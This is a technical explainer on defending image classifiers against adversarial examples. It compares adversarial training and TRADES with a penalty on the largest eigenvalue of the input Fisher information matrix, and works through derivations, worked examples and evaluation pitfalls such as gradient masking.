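# Penalising Fisher information instead of training on adversarial examples

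## What problem is a Fisher-information penalty meant to solve?

A Fisher-information penalty is an extra term in a classifier's training loss that makes the classifier's predictions less sensitive to small changes in the input, especially changes chosen by an attacker to cause a mistake. The standard defence against such changes is adversarial training, which attacks the current model at every training step and then trains it on the attacked inputs. This works up to a point, but it requires a lot of computation. The penalty is an attempt to get the same protection from a formula, without running the attack.

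### Classifiers and adversarial examples

The classifiers in question are mostly neural networks that sort images into $K$ classes. For an input $x$ the network computes one score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the network's answer is the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label $y$. Here the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is.

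A network can classify ordinary images accurately and still misclassify images that are almost identical to them. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign each one to a chosen wrong class. The changes they found were hardly visible, and they called the altered images adversarial examples. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square, with pixels running from 0 to 1) reduced the accuracy of two of their models to zero. When they instead added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, enough to make the digits hard to read, 51% were still classified correctly. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size, and the Fisher proposal relies on this.

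*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such directions exist using only a linear model. Suppose a score is $w^\top x$, with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$. Moving every input by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, raises the score by $\epsilon m n$. This increase grows with $n$, so it can be large for an image, which has thousands of inputs, even though no input moves by more than $\epsilon$.

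To make this measurable, researchers fix a budget $\epsilon$ and let the attacker add any perturbation $\delta$ whose size in a stated norm is at most $\epsilon$. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single input number, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The two norms allow different perturbations. CIFAR-10, the dataset behind most of the results here, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, each made of $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ numbers. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets every number change by about 3% of its range. A perturbation that uses this full allowance everywhere has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times a common $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. But that $\ell_2$ budget permits a change of 0.5 to a single number, which the $\ell_\infty$ budget forbids.

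### Adversarial training and its cost

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the defender's problem in the form that the field has used since:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack: find the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss $L$ the most. The outer minimisation is training, on whatever the attack came up with. For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack starts at a random point within the budget and repeats the step

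$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left( x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y) \right) \right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the point back inside the budget whenever it has left. (The sign belongs to the $\ell_\infty$ version; for $\ell_2$ the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled.)

The evidence that an approximate attack is good enough to train on is experimental. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, although the maxima lay far apart. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, though, as they acknowledged, it does not rule out a rare, much worse perturbation. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven PGD steps at a budget of 8/255, classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. An ordinarily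 trained network classifies about 95% of clean images correctly and none under the same kind of attack.

Adversarial training is slow because of its inner loop. An ordinary training update takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Each PGD step adds another of each, because it needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. An update with $k$ attack steps therefore takes about $k+1$ times as much computation as an ordinary one. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives this count and reports training times. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes, training took 811 minutes without an attack, 2,053 minutes with a two-step attack and 5,157 minutes with a seven-step one. These increases, by factors of 2.5 and 6.4, are somewhat smaller than the factors of 3 and 8 expected from the count. On CIFAR-10, the seven-step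 attack raised the time from 780 minutes to 5,418. Shafahi and colleagues also noted that earlier teams had used 53 and 128 graphics processors for adversarial training on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs.

A penalty has to take less compute than adversarial training with a single-step attack, as well as with a seven-step one, because *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) achieved comparable robustness with a single step from a random start.

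### The divergence term in TRADES

The min-max objective measures both whether the prediction is correct and whether it stays the same when the input changes. A Fisher penalty addresses only the second, so it helps to have an objective that separates the two. This requires a way to measure how much two predictions differ.

The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same classes,

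$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If a perturbation shifts a two-class prediction from $(0.9, 0.1)$ to $(0.6, 0.4)$, the divergence is $0.9 \log 1.5 + 0.1 \log 0.25 \approx 0.226$. In the opposite order it is 0.311, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense. The predicted class has not changed in this example, so a divergence can be sizeable without any misclassification.

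*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) writes the error under attack as the sum of the ordinary error and a boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary. Reducing one can increase the other. In the paper's toy example, the correct label alternates along a line at intervals of length $\epsilon$. A perfect classifier then has an ordinary error of 0% but an error under attack of 100%, because every point lies within $\epsilon$ of a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% with or without an attack.

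Their training method, TRADES, puts a price on each part. In its common form it is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( p(\cdot|x) \,\|\, p(\cdot|x+\delta) \right) \right]$$

The clean loss rewards correct answers. The divergence term measures the furthest that any perturbation in the budget can push the prediction, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Zhang and colleagues wrote this term with a general loss and used cross-entropy in their experiments. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) is one of several later papers that describe it as a KL divergence. The choice makes no difference to the attack, because cross-entropy equals KL divergence plus the entropy of the first distribution, here $p(\cdot|x)$, which does not depend on $\delta$.

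On CIFAR-10, increasing $\beta$ from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 49.14% to 56.61%. TRADES doesn't save any computation, because it still runs PGD to find the worst $\delta$, with ten steps per update in these experiments.

A Fisher penalty approximates the divergence term in TRADES. The TRADES attack cannot start at $x$ itself, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when $\delta = 0$, so its gradient there is also zero and gives no direction to follow. Zhang and colleagues therefore started the attack from $x$ plus a tiny amount of random noise. The zero gradient also suggests how to approximate the divergence. When a smooth function's value and slope are both zero at a point, its curvature determines how it behaves nearby, and a matrix can describe that curvature.

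### From the worst perturbation to an eigenvalue

An eigenvector of a matrix $A$ is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning: $Av = \lambda v$. The stretching factor $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. For example, the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has the eigenvector $(1, 1)$ with eigenvalue 9 and the eigenvector $(1, -1)$ with eigenvalue 1. Now let $\delta$ be any vector of length 1 and compute $\delta^\top A \delta$. The vector $(1, 0)$ gives 5. The largest possible result is 9, along $(1, 1)$, and the smallest is 1, along $(1, -1)$. If $A$ described the sensitivity of a classifier for two-pixel images, brightening both pixels together would disturb the prediction nine times as much as brightening one and darkening the other by the same amounts. To find the worst direction one would not have to search at all. One would read it off the matrix.

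A regularisation penalty is a term the designer adds to the loss to discourage some property of the model. Its weight sets how much accuracy on the training data to give up for this. The divergence term in TRADES is such a penalty, but it takes a lot of compute because each evaluation includes an attack.

For a small perturbation $\delta$, the KL divergence between the predictions at $x$ and $x+\delta$ is close to $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta$, where $F(x)$ is the Fisher information matrix with respect to the input. Its largest value over perturbations with $\ell_2$ norm at most $\epsilon$ is therefore about $\frac{1}{2}\epsilon^2 \lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $F(x)$. The proposal is to train on the ordinary loss plus a multiple of $\lambda_{\max}$, without generating adversarial examples.

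*Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proposed this loss and presented it as a simple change that adds one term and requires retraining once. The same mathematics can also be used for training on adversarial examples. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for the worst case, then uses the top eigenvector to generate perturbed inputs and trains on them in the usual way.

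### Telling real robustness from apparent robustness

The usual score for a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. This score depends on the attack as well as the model, because a weak attack misses some adversarial examples and makes the score too high.

This has happened often. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. A model masks its gradients when they are useless for finding the adversarial examples that still exist. PGD follows gradients, so it fails, and the model looks robust. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks that worked around the masking, and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially. The adversarial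 training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not depend on masking. Warning signs of masking include a one-step attack that beats a many-step attack, and an attack that fails on some inputs even with an unlimited perturbation budget.

Masking does not require an exotic design. Very confident predictions are enough, as Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is

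$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

When $p_y$ is close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0 and the whole expression vanishes. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces this state, called saturation, without changing the classifier's decisions. One CIFAR-10 model in their tests had 81.30% accuracy on clean images. A version of PGD that followed the cross-entropy gradient only reduced this to 79.67%, which made the model look very robust, but stronger attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

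The stronger attacks came from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein built as a minimum test for new defences. Two are forms of PGD that set their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. A third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Of 49 models from published defences, 48 had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. Adversarially trained models lost much less. The network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and TRADES from 56.43% to 53.08%.

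A Fisher penalty needs this kind of test more than most defences do. The matrix $F(x)$ is built from gradients of the log-probabilities with respect to the input, weighted by the probabilities, so saturation shrinks it just as it shrinks the gradient that PGD follows. Training can therefore, in principle, lower $\lambda_{\max}$ by making the model overconfident, without changing the adversarial examples. The norms also differ, since $\lambda_{\max}$ describes the worst case within an $\ell_2$ budget, whereas 43 of the 49 models that Croce and Hein tested had been trained for $\ell_\infty$.

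The proposal therefore has to provide real robustness and use less compute than the attack it replaces. On CIFAR-10 at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget, real robustness means an AutoAttack score comparable to 44% or 53%. A penalty on $\lambda_{\max}$ needs extra passes through the network to estimate the eigenvalue and differentiate it, but it could still use less compute than the attack. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, put the compute for a closely related penalty at no more than three times that of ordinary training. PGD with seven steps takes about eight times as much as ordinary training.

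## Why does the Fisher information matrix measure local sensitivity?

A Fisher penalty depends on one approximation. If $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities at $x$ and the perturbation $\delta$ is small,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( p(x) \,\|\, p(x+\delta) \right) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top F(x)\, \delta$$

where the input Fisher matrix is

$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \, g_i g_i^\top, \qquad g_i = \nabla_x \log p_i(x)$$

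The gradient $g_i$ lists how fast the log-probability of class $i$ changes with each input number. If the input has $d$ numbers, $g_i$ has $d$ entries and $F(x)$ is a $d \times d$ matrix. Putting the second formula into the first gives

$$\delta^\top F(x)\, \delta = \sum_i p_i \, (g_i^\top \delta)^2$$

For a small $\delta$, $g_i^\top \delta$ is roughly the change in $\log p_i$. The expression is therefore roughly the average squared change in log-probability, weighted by class probability. It is zero when $\delta$ leaves every log-probability unchanged to first order, and large when $\delta$ changes the log-probabilities of likely classes a lot.

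### Deriving the approximation

Wei and colleagues give the derivation in full. It starts from the definition of the divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_i p_i(x) \left[ \log p_i(x) - \log p_i(x+\delta) \right]$$

and replaces $\log p_i(x+\delta)$ with its second-order Taylor expansion,

$$\log p_i(x+\delta) \approx \log p_i(x) + g_i^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H_i\, \delta$$

where $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\log p_i$ with respect to the input.

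The zeroth-order term, $\log p_i(x)$, cancels the $\log p_i(x)$ already in the bracket, as it must, because the divergence of a distribution from itself is zero.

The first-order term contributes $-\sum_i p_i g_i^\top \delta$. By the rule for differentiating a logarithm, $g_i = \nabla p_i / p_i$, so $p_i g_i$ is simply $\nabla p_i$, and

$$\sum_i p_i g_i = \sum_i \nabla p_i = \nabla \sum_i p_i = \nabla 1 = 0$$

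The probabilities sum to one at every input. Whatever probability some classes gain, the others lose, and the first-order changes cancel.

That leaves the second-order term, $-\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top \left( \sum_i p_i H_i \right) \delta$. Differentiating $g_i = \nabla p_i / p_i$ once more gives

$$H_i = \frac{\nabla^2 p_i}{p_i} - g_i g_i^\top$$

Multiplying by $p_i$ and summing over the classes turns the first part into $\nabla^2 \sum_i p_i$, which is zero for the same reason as before, and the second part into $-F(x)$. The two minus signs cancel, leaving $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta$.

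Helland and VanHoudnos (2021) note in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers* that the remaining error is third-order in the length of $\delta$. Halving a small perturbation divides the main term by four and the error by about eight.

*Model-centric Data Manifold* (Grementieri and Fioresi, 2021) omits the factor $\frac{1}{2}$ from the same expansion. This is harmless there because the paper uses the expansion to find which directions change the prediction, not by how much, but using that version to predict a divergence would give twice the right answer.

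The second derivatives of the network have dropped out, so $F(x)$ describes the curvature of the divergence using only first derivatives. This is convenient for networks with rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The logits of such a network are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, but the divergence still curves because the softmax function is nonlinear. The gradients do not exist at the kinks between the linear pieces, though the kinks have zero volume, so an input will almost never lie on one.

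### The same matrix from logits and from probabilities

Backpropagation gives the derivatives of the logits more directly than those of the log-probabilities. Since $\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$,

$$g_i = \nabla z_i - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$$

Each $g_i$ is the gradient of one logit minus the average gradient of all the logits. $F(x)$ is then the covariance matrix of the logit gradients when the class is drawn from the model's predicted distribution. Raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the softmax output, and subtracting the average gradient removes this shared change.

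Let $J$ be the logit Jacobian, the $K \times d$ matrix whose rows are the gradients $\nabla z_i$. In matrix form the covariance is

$$F(x) = J^\top \left( \mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top \right) J$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

With the probability Jacobian $J_p$, whose rows are the gradients $\nabla p_i$, the formula is different. Substituting $g_i = \nabla p_i / p_i$ into the definition of $F(x)$ gives

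$$F(x) = J_p^\top \, \mathrm{diag}(1/p) \, J_p$$

Helland and VanHoudnos use this form. *The Geometry of Manifold Learning* (Novelli, Tron and colleagues, 2026) relates the probability Jacobian $J_p$ to the logit Jacobian $J$ by $J_p = (\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)\, J$. The two are easy to confuse, and putting the probability Jacobian into the logit formula would count the effect of the softmax several times.

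The logit form separates two reasons why a prediction can be sensitive. The network's $J$ may have large entries, or the model may be undecided, which makes the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ larger. Sun (2026), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, proves that the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is at most twice the largest value of $p_i(1-p_i)$. This bound is never more than one half, and it shrinks towards zero as one probability approaches 1.

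With two classes all of this fits on one line. Suppose a model gives class 1 the probability $\sigma = 1/(1+e^{-w^\top x})$, where $w$ is a vector of weights. Then $F(x) = \sigma(1-\sigma)\, w w^\top$, its only non-zero eigenvalue is $\sigma(1-\sigma)\|w\|_2^2$, and the worst divergence is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^2\, \sigma(1-\sigma)\, \|w\|_2^2$$

as Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) found in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the factor $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is 0.25, and at $\sigma = 0.99$ it is 0.0099. The same weights therefore give an eigenvalue 25 times smaller at an input where the model is confident.

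### An example with three classes

Take a classifier with two inputs and three classes whose logits are $z_1 = x_1$, $z_2 = x_2$ and $z_3 = -x_1 - x_2$. The logit Jacobian has the rows $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. At $x = 0$ all the logits are zero, so each class has probability 1/3. The rows of $J$ add up to zero, so the average gradient is zero and nothing needs subtracting:

$$F = \frac{1}{3} J^\top J = \frac{1}{3} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

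This matrix has eigenvalue 1 in the direction $(1, 1)$ and 1/3 in the direction $(1, -1)$, so raising both inputs changes the prediction three times as much as raising one and lowering the other by the same amounts. Raising both raises two logits and lowers the third by twice as much. Raising one input and lowering the other leaves the third logit unchanged.

### Most directions do nothing

The example has three classes and two non-zero eigenvalues. In general, with $K$ classes, $F(x)$ has at most $K-1$ non-zero eigenvalues, however many inputs there are. This follows from the derivation, where $F(x)$ combines $K$ vectors $g_1, \dots, g_K$ that satisfy $\sum_i p_i g_i = 0$. Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so each vector is a combination of the others, and together they span at most $K-1$ dimensions. A perturbation at right angles to all of them has $\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta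 = 0$. *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* (2024) states the bound of $K-1$. Helland and VanHoudnos give the looser bound of $K$, which follows from the shape of the Jacobian alone.

For CIFAR-10, $F(x)$ has $3{,}072 \times 3{,}072$ entries, about 9.4 million, but at most nine non-zero eigenvalues. For ImageNet, with 150,528 inputs and 1,000 classes, it has at most 999. Grementieri and Fioresi call the remaining directions "noise directions". When they moved an MNIST image step by step along such directions, it turned into noise that a person could no longer read, but the network still assigned it to the original class with high confidence.

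The low rank also explains why random noise is much less harmful than an attack. For a perturbation of length $\epsilon$ in a random direction, the average of $\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta$ is $\epsilon^2$ times the trace divided by $d$. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so it is at most $(K-1)\,\lambda_{\max}$. A perturbation of the same length in the worst direction gives $\epsilon^2 \lambda_{\max}$, which is at least $d/(K-1)$ times the average. For CIFAR-10, this ratio is $3{,}072/9$, or about 341. Because the divergence grows with the square of the length, random noise would have to be at least 18 times as long to have the same effect, assuming that the approximation still held at that length. Szegedy and colleagues saw a gap of this kind when networks classified digits correctly under heavy noise but misclassified them after a faint, chosen perturbation.

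### The worst perturbation and its size

To find the worst perturbation of length at most $\epsilon$, write $\delta$ in terms of the eigenvectors of $F(x)$. The matrix is symmetric, so it has $d$ eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_d$ of length 1 at right angles to each other, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d \ge 0$. If $\delta = \sum_j c_j v_j$, then the squared length of $\delta$ is $\sum_j c_j^2$ and

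$$\delta^\top F(x)\, \delta = \sum_j \lambda_j c_j^2 \le \lambda_1 \sum_j c_j^2 \le \lambda_1 \epsilon^2$$

Both inequalities become equalities when $\delta = \pm \epsilon v_1$, so the best use of the budget is to spend all of it on the top eigenvector. Writing $\lambda_{\max}$ for $\lambda_1$,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( p(x) \,\|\, p(x+\delta) \right) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \epsilon^2 \lambda_{\max}$$

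In the three-class example with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives $\frac{1}{2} \times 0.01 \times 1 = 0.0050$. To compare this with the exact value, note that the logits always sum to zero, so the divergence from $x = 0$ is $\log \left( \frac{1}{3} \sum_i e^{z_i} \right)$. The perturbation $+\epsilon v_1$ adds 0.0707 to both inputs, which makes the logits 0.0707, 0.0707 and $-0.1414$ and the divergence 0.0049. With $-\epsilon v_1$, all the signs flip and the divergence is 0.0051. Each differs from the formula by a little over 2%. The formula gives the same value for both perturbations because $\delta^\top F\,\delta$ is the same for $\delta$ and $-\delta$. The exact values differ because of the third-order term, which changes sign with $\delta$.

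An attacker has to choose the eigenvector's sign. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, built a one-step attack that adds the top eigenvector, or subtracts it if adding it does not raise the loss on the correct label. A penalty on $\lambda_{\max}$ does not need this check because it lowers the sensitivity in both directions at once.

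A small $\lambda_{\max}$ also limits how fast any single class probability can change. The matrix $J_p^\top \mathrm{diag}(1/p) J_p$ is a sum of one positive semidefinite term per class, so no term can exceed the total. Helland and VanHoudnos use this to show that $\|\nabla p_i\|_2^2 \le p_i \lambda_{\max}$ for every class.

The result is specific to the $\ell_2$ norm. In the same example, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 allows the perturbation $(0.1, 0.1)$, which gives $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F\,\delta = 0.010$, twice the $\ell_2$ value. With $d$ inputs, the $\ell_\infty$ worst case can be anything from one to $d$ times the $\ell_2$ worst case at the same $\epsilon$, and finding it is no longer an eigenvalue problem. Helland and VanHoudnos state a lemma that the trace of $F(x)$ is an upper bound for both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ budgets, but their proof covers only $\ell_2$. The example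 contradicts the $\ell_\infty$ claim, because the trace is 4/3 but $(1, 1)$ is within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1 and gives $\delta^\top F\,\delta = 2$.

### Why it needs no label, and why a gradient step fails

The average in the definition of $F(x)$ is over classes drawn from the model's own prediction. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) adds that it is not over random weights or random inputs. Miyato and colleagues call the drawn classes "virtual" labels. Computing $F(x)$ therefore does not require the correct label, so a penalty on it can use unlabelled images in training.

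Using only the correct label would give a different matrix from $F$. If the correct class in the example is the first, the gradient is $g_1 = (1, 0)$, and the top eigenvector of $g_1 g_1^\top$ lies along $(1, 0)$. If the correct class is the third, the gradient is $g_3 = (-1, -1)$, and the top eigenvalue of $g_3 g_3^\top$ is 2. Averaging the outer products over all three classes gives $F$, with eigenvalues 1 and 1/3.

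The disadvantage is that $F(x)$ contains no information about whether the prediction is right. A classifier that gives every image the same probabilities has $F(x) = 0$ everywhere. Training therefore still needs the ordinary loss to make the classifier accurate, just as TRADES needs the clean loss.

The expansion also shows why the TRADES attack cannot start at $x$ itself. Near $x$, the gradient of the divergence with respect to $\delta$ is approximately $F(x)\,\delta$, which is zero at $\delta = 0$ however large $\lambda_{\max}$ is. The cross-entropy loss on a correct label $y$, by contrast, has a first-order change of $-g_y^\top \delta$ that nothing cancels. In the example, if the third class is correct, moving by $+\epsilon v_1$ raises this loss from 1.099 to 1.245. The increase of 0.146 is about 30 times the divergence from the same move, 0.0049.

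TRADES solves this problem by starting from a small random perturbation $\delta_0$. The gradient there is about $F(x)\,\delta_0$, and multiplying by $F(x)$ stretches the component of $\delta_0$ along the top eigenvector more than any other. In the example, a start along $(1, 0)$ is 45 degrees from the top eigenvector, and multiplying by $F$ gives a vector along $(2, 1)$, which is 18 degrees away. The usual methods for computing $\lambda_{\max}$ are based on repeating this multiplication.

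### Input Fisher matrix and parameter Fisher matrix

In statistics, Fisher information describes how much data reveal about an unknown parameter of the distribution that produced them. Most work on neural networks takes the weights $\theta$ as the parameter. An attacker cannot change the weights of a trained model, though, only the input, and for this reason Zhao and colleagues treat $x$ as the parameter instead. The two matrices are

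$$F(x) = \sum_i p_i \, \nabla_x \log p_i \, (\nabla_x \log p_i)^\top, \qquad F_\theta = \sum_i p_i \, \nabla_\theta \log p_i \, (\nabla_\theta \log p_i)^\top$$

Both come from the same expansion of the KL divergence, the first for a change in the input and the second for a change in the weights. For a softmax classifier they even share the middle factor $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. But they measure different things, as the two-class model from earlier shows. There the probability depends on $w^\top x$, so

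$$F(x) = \sigma(1-\sigma)\, w w^\top, \qquad F_w = \sigma(1-\sigma)\, x x^\top$$

Large weights make the prediction sensitive to the input, and a large input makes it sensitive to the weights. The Fisher information matrix for the input can therefore be large while the one for the weights is small, or the reverse.

The parameter Fisher matrix is usually a sum or average over a whole dataset, whereas a penalty on $F(x)$ treats each image separately. The parameter matrix is best known for its use in natural gradient descent, a training method that rescales each update by the matrix's inverse, so that the size of a step reflects how much the predictions change rather than how far the weights move. It also appears in research on sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values. Sun's paper lists both uses and concerns this matrix throughout,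 although his bound on the middle factor applies equally to $F(x)$. Penalising the top eigenvalue of $F_\theta$ is meant to find weights that generalise well, and does not directly limit what an attacker can do to an image.

The parameter and input Fisher matrices are especially easy to confuse in work on adversarial examples that uses the parameter matrix. Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, used it to detect attacked images, and they contrast their approach with work that treats the input as the parameter. They expected an image that fits badly with what the network has learned to produce large gradients with respect to the weights. Even a small network has around a million weights, which makes the full matrix far too big to compute, so they reduced it to a single number per image, such as the trace or $v^\top F_\theta v$, where $v$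 is the direction the weights would move in a training step on the image with the network's own predicted label.

Martin and Elster trained a convolutional network on MNIST to 98.5% test accuracy, then attacked the test images with a ten-step gradient attack, which reduced the accuracy to 52.5%. As a detector of attacked images, the trace of $F_\theta$ had an area under the curve of 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen attacked image had a larger trace than a randomly chosen clean one 94% of the time. The area was 0.92 for $v^\top F_\theta v$, or 0.93 with $v$ scaled to length 1. They note that MNIST is occasionally considered too simple for serious adversarial attacks. Their result is evidence that attacked images have unusual weight gradients, but it has no bearing on whether shrinking $\lambda_{\max}$ of $F(x)$ would have made the attack harder.

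### The Fisher matrix as a metric

Fisher information also has a geometric interpretation, which the statistician Shun'ichi Amari developed into a field called information geometry. A metric here is a rule that gives the length of a very small step at each point of a space, and the Fisher matrix is a metric on the space of probability distributions. $F(x)$ extends this metric to inputs by defining the length of a small step from $x$ to $x+\delta$ as the distance between the two predictions, $\sqrt{\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta}$. The metric on inputs is degenerate because a step along a noise direction has length zero.

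A theorem by Nikolai Chentsov gives another reason to use this matrix rather than some other measure of sensitivity. He proved that, apart from a constant factor, the Fisher metric is the only metric on probability distributions that stays the same when they are redescribed without losing information. The choice of KL divergence therefore matters less than it seems to. Reversing the order of the two distributions gives the same second-order term, and Sun notes that the Fisher matrix describes the local behaviour of every divergence in a broad family that includes KL. Describing the output by logits or by probabilities also makes no difference, as the two formulas for $F(x)$ showed.

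The eigenvalues of $F(x)$ depend on the units of the input, because they measure the change in the prediction relative to the Euclidean length of $\delta$. If pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, every eigenvalue falls by a factor of $255^2 = 65{,}025$, although the classifier and its adversarial examples are the same. The product $\epsilon^2 \lambda_{\max}$ does not change if $\epsilon$ is in the same units as the input. Values of $\lambda_{\max}$ from two papers are comparable only if both papers scale their inputs in the same way.

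## How far from the input does the approximation hold?

The formula $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta$ becomes exact only as the perturbation shrinks to zero, but an attacker will use all of a fixed budget. A penalty on $\lambda_{\max}$ is therefore useful only if the formula still approximates the divergence for perturbations that large. For $\ell_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10, the budget is commonly 0.5. A two-class linear model is a good first test because one can calculate the true divergence and compare it with the formula's value.

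### A test with two classes

Let $z = w^\top x + b$ be the first class's logit minus the second's, where $b$ is a constant. The first class then has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\lambda_{\max} = p(1-p)\|w\|_2^2$, as before. The decision boundary is at $z = 0$, an $\ell_2$ distance of $|z|/\|w\|_2$ from the input.

Take $\|w\|_2 = 10$ and $z = 5$. The model gives the first class a probability of 0.9933, $\lambda_{\max}$ is $0.00665 \times 100 = 0.665$, and the boundary is 0.5 away. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ along the top eigenvector lowers $z$ by $10\epsilon$ if it points towards the boundary and raises it by $10\epsilon$ if it points away. If $z'$ is the new value, the exact divergence is

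$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log(1+e^{z'}) - \log(1+e^{z}) - p\,(z'-z)$$

| Distance $\epsilon$ | Formula $\frac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\lambda_{\max}$ | True, towards the boundary | True, away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000033 | 0.000034 | 0.000032 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0047 | 0.0025 |
| 0.25 | 0.021 | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.653 | 0.027 |

At a distance of 0.01, the formula is accurate to about 3%. At 0.5, where the attacker reaches the boundary, the true divergence is nearly eight times what the formula gives. For a step of the same size in the harmless direction, the true divergence is a third of what the formula gives.

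The formula is much more accurate when the model is uncertain. At $z = 0$ the eigenvalue is 25, and for a step of 0.1 in either direction the formula gives 0.125, while the true value is 0.120.

The difference comes from the softmax function. When the model is confident, the second class has a probability of about $e^{-z}$, so reducing $z$ by 1 multiplies that probability by about 2.7. The divergence therefore grows exponentially with distance at first, faster than the quadratic approximation.

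### The formula holds for changes of much less than one logit

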